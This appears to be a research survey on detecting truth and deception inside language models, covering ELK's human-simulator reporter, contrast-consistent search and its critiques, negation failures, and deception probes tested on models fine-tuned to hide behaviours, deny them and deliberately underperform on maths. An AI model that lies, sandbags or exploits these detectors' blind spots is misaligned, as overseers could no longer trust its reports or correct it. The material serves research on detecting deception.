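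This case is harder than the black cats. Anyone can label a white cat correctly, but the two reporters disagree only in situations that fool people, so people would label those situations wrongly.

Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the person both reason with Bayes nets, which are diagrams of variables and the probabilities that connect them. They accept that a real system would be messier, but doubt that this would make an honest reporter easier to train. They find it plausible that training would produce the direct translator, since the predictor has already worked out what is happening, but they argue that nothing in the training data guarantees this.

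One proposed remedy is to reward reporters whose answers depend more on the predictor's internal state, since a human simulator needs only the footage and the actions. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. Suppose a person who saw the footage would be 70 per cent sure that the diamond was there. A reporter could use the predictor's state to generate random numbers and answer "yes" in 70 per cent of such cases. Its answers would vary with the state but reveal nothing the state represents about the diamond.

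A truth probe is a very small reporter, too simple to simulate a person. It could still report what people would accept as true, rather than what is true, by reading a variable the model may already have. A model that represents what people would accept as true can more easily predict what they write.

### Finding truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid the labeller altogether. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It has four steps:

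1. Take a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write it once with the answer "Yes" (x⁺) and once with the answer "No" (x⁻).
2. Run both versions through the model and record the activations.
3. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for the "No" versions. This is meant to remove the difference between the two final words.
4. Fit a probe p(x) = σ(θ·φ(x) + b) to the adjusted activations φ(x). The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, which the method treats as the probability that x is true.

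With p⁺ and p⁻ for the probabilities of the two versions, the loss for each question is

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always answering 0.5, so the second term, the confidence loss, penalises the probe unless at least one probability is close to zero. For p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. When both probabilities are 0.5, it is 0.25.

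CCS averaged 71.2 per cent accuracy across five language models and ten sets of questions. The models' own answers, corrected for bias towards particular answers, averaged 67.2 per cent, and probes trained with labels averaged 83.7 per cent. The loss doesn't determine which side of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored CCS both ways and kept the better result, which meant its accuracy couldn't fall below 50 per cent.

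They also put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one, to encourage the model to answer wrongly too. Most of the models were unaffected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent. The accuracy of CCS on that model rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. This is evidence, from one model, that the CCS direction doesn't simply represent what the model is about to say.

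### Any yes-or-no property will do

The case for CCS rests on the claim that few properties other than truth are consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no property of a question is. Let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose that the probe gives p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Then

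consistency: [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

confidence: min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

The property could be that the question contains an even number of letters. The probe would then answer "yes" to every such question and "no" to the rest, with zero loss. There is also a proof of a version for probes that give intermediate probabilities. The reason is that exchanging p⁺ and p⁻ for any one question reverses the probe's answer to that question and leaves the loss unchanged.

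The theorem doesn't show that CCS will find such a property. A linear probe would need a direction for it, and few models are likely to have one for even numbers of letters. What CCS finds in practice depends on which properties are prominent in the activations, so Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

Researchers asked a language model whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS's accuracy on sentiment fell to chance. From many of its random starting points, it instead classified the prompts perfectly by the added word. Principal component analysis and k-means clustering, two standard methods for finding patterns in unlabelled data, also separated the prompts by that word. A probe trained with labels could read the sentiment, so the activations still contained it.

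To do this, the probe needs a quantity that is high for "positive" with "Banana" and for "negative" with "Shed", and low for the other two combinations. Reading "Banana" alone wouldn't be enough, because both versions of a question end with the same extra word and would get the same score, which gives a high loss. Chinchilla evidently represented something like this quantity, though its use to the model is unclear.

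In a more realistic test, the prompt stated the opinion of a character called Alice, for example "Alice thinks it is positive". The unsupervised methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out in a footnote that this result has a rival interpretation too. The prompt contained "positive" or "negative" twice, once in Alice's opinion and once in the proposed answer, so Alice agreed with the answer exactly when the two words were the same. The methods may have detected matching words rather than Alice's opinion. Stating her opinion in other words, such as "Alice loved it", would help to separate the two interpretations.

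Another experiment avoided this problem by leaving the model to infer Alice's opinion. The task was to identify the topic of a text, and the examples in the prompt showed Alice answering correctly except when the topic was a company. Nearly half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for companies while remaining accurate on other topics. Farquhar and colleagues describe this as predicting her opinion, but according to the prompt, she gives wrong answers because she dislikes capitalism, which suggests she knows the right ones. "What Alice would say" therefore describes the probes' answers better than "what Alice believes", and it predicts the same answers as "the likely continuation of this text". The other two methods mostly stayed accurate in this experiment.

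The evidence also suggests that the consistency loss contributes little. Principal component analysis (PCA), which ignores consistency, agreed with CCS more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. Emmons calculated from the original results that PCA was 97 to 98 per cent as effective as CCS. Most of CCS's performance seems to come from pairing each question with both of its answers.

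*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to repair CCS. It observes that subtracting the averages removes only the most prominent difference between the two versions. The next most prominent difference may not be knowledge. A researcher who knew about "Banana" and "Shed" could subtract a separate average for each of the four combinations of word and answer, after which a linear probe could no longer separate the prompts by word. This is much harder for a property that nobody has noticed.

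Burns has suggested that a model may have only a few truth-like variables, so people could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect there to be many, because representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict text from the internet. Neither side has counted them, and even with a short list, people would still have to decide which variable represented the model's own view.

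### Adding the word "not"

Labelled data don't prevent similar mistakes. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on thousands of labelled statements about animals, cities, chemical elements and other subjects. The probes were fairly accurate on subjects they hadn't been trained on. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment with LLaMA-30B, then added "not" to some of the statements.

| Layer | Scientific facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after training on negated statements about companies |
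|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| Fourth from last | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Eighth from last | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |

The probes in the last column had also trained on the original, unnegated facts.

Levinstein and Herrmann list "true and contains no negation" among the properties a truth probe might have found. A probe for that property would classify every negated statement as false, and since about half of them are false, it would score about 50 per cent. A probe that ignored "not" would be right only when it had misjudged the version without "not", in about 18 per cent of cases. The real probes scored between these two figures, so they seem to have responded partly to whether the rest of the sentence was true. "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" would get a fairly high truth score because the earth does orbit the sun.

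"The statement is true" and "the claim without 'not' is true" are related like "black" and "mine" in Othello. They always agree on statements without "not", as the Othello labels agreed on black's moves, and always disagree on statements with "not".

CCS had a different problem with negation. When Levinstein and Herrmann trained it on pairs of plain sentences and their negations, it reached a low loss but was only 50 to 57 per cent accurate. In the last layer, it gave sentences without "not" an average probability of 0.97 and their negations 0.04, so it had learned to detect the word "not". CCS subtracts each group's average activation to prevent this. The subtraction should largely work for a linear probe, because it gives both groups the same average position along every direction. The probes that produced these figures had a hidden layer, which lets them use other differences between the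 groups, though Levinstein and Herrmann report similar outcomes for the other designs they tried.

Marks and Tegmark designed new data sets in 2023, partly in response to this criticism. The data sets included positive and negated statements about cities, which also help to separate whether a statement is true from how likely it is to appear in text. For example, "Paris is not in Peru" is true, but few people have a reason to write it. In some cases, the direction that separated true statements from false ones differed between the positive and negated statements. One of Marks and Tegmark's hypotheses was that models represent truth separately for different kinds of statement and have no single variable for it.

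*Truth is Universal* gives a more optimistic answer. It proposes a classifier designed to handle negation and reports 94 per cent accuracy on simple statements and 95 per cent on more complicated lies. The problem also seems less severe in more capable models. However, handling negation correctly is only one property expected of a truth direction. A direction for "widely believed" would also have it, because people who believe that Paris is in France reject the claim that it isn't.

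### What a deception probe might detect

If a probe is meant to detect deception, there are more candidates for what it detects. Williams and colleagues describe a common philosophical view that deceiving means intentionally causing a false belief, while lying means asserting something false that one doesn't believe. Falsehood, disbelief and the intention to mislead usually occur together in a lie, but each can occur without the others.

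| Case | False? | Does the speaker believe it? | Intended to mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | Yes | No | Yes |
| Honest mistake | Yes | Yes | No |
| Line in a story | Yes | No | No |
| Misleading truth | No | Yes | Yes |

A perfect detector of falsehood would flag mistakes and fictional stories but miss misleading truths. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, objects that work on lie detectors tends to equate lying with deception. In his experiments with three open models, some reliably deceived people with misleading statements that weren't false. A truth probe can work as intended and still miss this kind of deception.

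The instruction to lie is another candidate for what a deception probe detects, because researchers usually obtain lies by asking for them. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, describe how to train a well-known deception probe they call the Apollo probe. Each training text begins with an instruction to be honest or deceptive, followed by a factual statement cut off five words before its end. The probe reads the last five tokens before the cut, where the statement is often not yet true or false. "Somebody has told the model to deceive" therefore fits the training data at least as well as "the model is lying".

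*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if someone told the model to deceive and the model gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right. This is a reasonable way to obtain reliable labels, but it means that every lie comes with an instruction to deceive. Its design also includes tests of each probe on other kinds of lie. These tests are important because researchers often validate such probes on data closely related to the training data, as *Is this lie detector really just a lie detector?* observes.

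### Lies without an instruction

Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tested detectors on models that had been trained to lie. They fine-tuned versions of two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters to have hidden behaviours and to deny them when asked. One version, for example, treated the user as female but claimed not to know the user's gender. Another deliberately did badly on maths questions in English. The tests included no instruction to lie.

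A model trained to deny something may not be lying, since it could have learned the denial as a reflex or come to believe it. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to lie or keep secrets, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. For their own models, they kept only replies whose written reasoning showed the hidden belief. They also tested the belief about the user's gender indirectly, for instance by asking for a French translation of "I was very pleased", in which the adjective depends on the speaker's gender. The version based on the newer Qwen model used the trained gender in 78 per cent of these new cases. An older model, which another group had trained to treat users as female, assumed a man in 23 per cent of its answers.

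The table compares three detectors on these models and on ordinary models instructed to lie. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so 0.5 is chance. All figures are medians.

| Detector | Accuracy, instructed lies | Accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
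| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The second detector reads the model's activations as the model answers a question about whether it lied. Some of the liars in the training data confessed and others denied lying, so the probe couldn't simply learn to detect the answer "yes". The third detector looks for a pattern in how likely the model is to answer "yes" to each of 50 unrelated questions posed after the reply.

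Part of the drop comes from the thresholds. An AUROC of 0.75 means that the Apollo probe still usually scored a lie above an honest answer, but a threshold set on ordinary conversations no longer separated the two. The threshold had also affected an earlier result for this probe. Its developers had reported that it caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive replies with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, but Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the detection rate was 73.2 per cent.

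Detecting the instruction does not fully explain the Apollo probe's results. When Cooney and colleagues used instructions instead of training to make ordinary models keep the gender secret, the probe's accuracy was still near chance. It may respond to something narrower, such as false answers to factual questions. The "Did you lie?" probe reached 0.85 in the same test, so its lower score on the trained models probably comes from the training, not the type of lie.

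A language model that read the written reasoning did best on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. This score is partly an artefact, because Cooney and colleagues had selected replies whose reasoning revealed the model's belief. They acknowledge that this is circular, since confirming that a model disbelieves what it says is itself a form of lie detection. In every lie they could confirm, the model both disbelieved its statement and revealed that disbelief in its reasoning. This is the SmartVault problem again, because nobody knows how to label the lies that matter most.

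How much this matters depends on what the detector is for. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "weak hope", that a detector will be one of several tools for finding misbehaviour, from a "strong hope", that it will support confident claims about what a model believes. A probe for general misbehaviour would be good enough for the weak hope. They consider the strong hope well out of reach. All the detectors were better at detecting instructed lies in more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71 across 31 models, but nobody has shown that this trend extends to lies learned in training.

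### Four standards for a belief

No single test isolates truth, so *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards that an internal variable should meet before anyone calls it a belief. A variable can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires the variable to be mostly right about things the model should know. If it weren't, it couldn't help explain why the model does well. But researchers can check accuracy only on settled questions, where the rival candidates mostly agree with truth.

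Coherence requires the variable to respect logic and keep the same value when a statement is rephrased. It should give "the cup is to the right of the dog" the same value as "the dog is to the left of the cup", and its value for "A and B" should be consistent with its values for A and B. This requirement can exclude more candidates than the negation test in CCS. Suppose one person believes A and B, a second believes only A, and a third believes only B. Most of them believe A and most believe B, but only one believes "A and B". Popular belief can therefore be incoherent, and a good set of combined statements could reveal this. "True and widely believed" can fail even the negation test, because neither a little-known truth nor its negation has that property. However, no test of logic can exclude the beliefs of a consistent character or the facts of a consistent story.

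Uniformity requires one way of reading the variable to work across subjects, from geography to arithmetic. Herrmann and Levinstein hope that a uniform variable could be trusted on subjects where nobody knows the answers. The differing directions for positive and negated statements about cities are weak evidence against uniformity. Uniformity also wouldn't rule out the interpretation "what a labeller would accept", which applies to every subject, so a researcher could confirm that the variable was uniform wherever labels were available and still misinterpret it.

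Use requires the model to rely on the variable in the way that a belief should guide behaviour. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, someone asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple into the rain. If pushing the representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood makes the model recommend the newspaper, that is evidence that the model uses the representation. Marks and Tegmark intervened more directly. They asked a model whether a statement was true, shifted its activations along the supposed truth direction, and measured the effect on the probabilities of "True" and "False".

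The umbrella question can't separate "true" from "widely believed", because both interpretations predict the same answer. A better task would ask both what most people would say about a common misconception and what would happen in an experiment. Changing a truth variable should affect the second answer much more than the first. The same idea could help with the SmartVault. If the predictor outputs footage of a diamond only because of tampering, switching off its variable for tampering should change that footage. Changing a variable for what a person would conclude should not change the footage, unless that person's actions affect it. These tests require finding the variables first, and Herrmann and Levinstein caution that nobody understands a language model's overall algorithm well enough to say in general how it should use its beliefs.

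The evidence so far rules out different candidates for different probes.

| Probe and test | Largely ruled out | Still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Probes trained on labelled facts, tested on negated ones | True; true and free of negation | The claim without "not" is true, widely believed or probable as text |
| CCS on UnifiedQA, after wrong examples | What the model is about to say | True; widely believed |
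| CCS on Chinchilla, with Alice's stated opinion | True | Alice agrees; a word is repeated |
| CCS on plain sentences and their negations | True | Contains no "not", in two of three layers |
| Altering the truth direction during true-or-false questions | A direction that the model doesn't use | True; widely believed; what a labeller would accept |
| Apollo probe on trained and instructed secrets | Lying in general; any instruction to deceive | Some kinds of instructed falsehood |

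None of these experiments directly tests the interpretation that the probe detects "likely to be marked true by the labeller". That would require labellers who make mistakes and a researcher who knows the right answers. The researcher could recruit people who share a misconception, fit a probe to their labels on other subjects, and then apply it to statements about the misconception. If the probe's outputs matched the labellers' mistaken beliefs, "true" would be the wrong name for what it detects. Outputs that matched the facts instead would be encouraging evidence that it detects truth, but only for mistakes that somebody was able to recognise.
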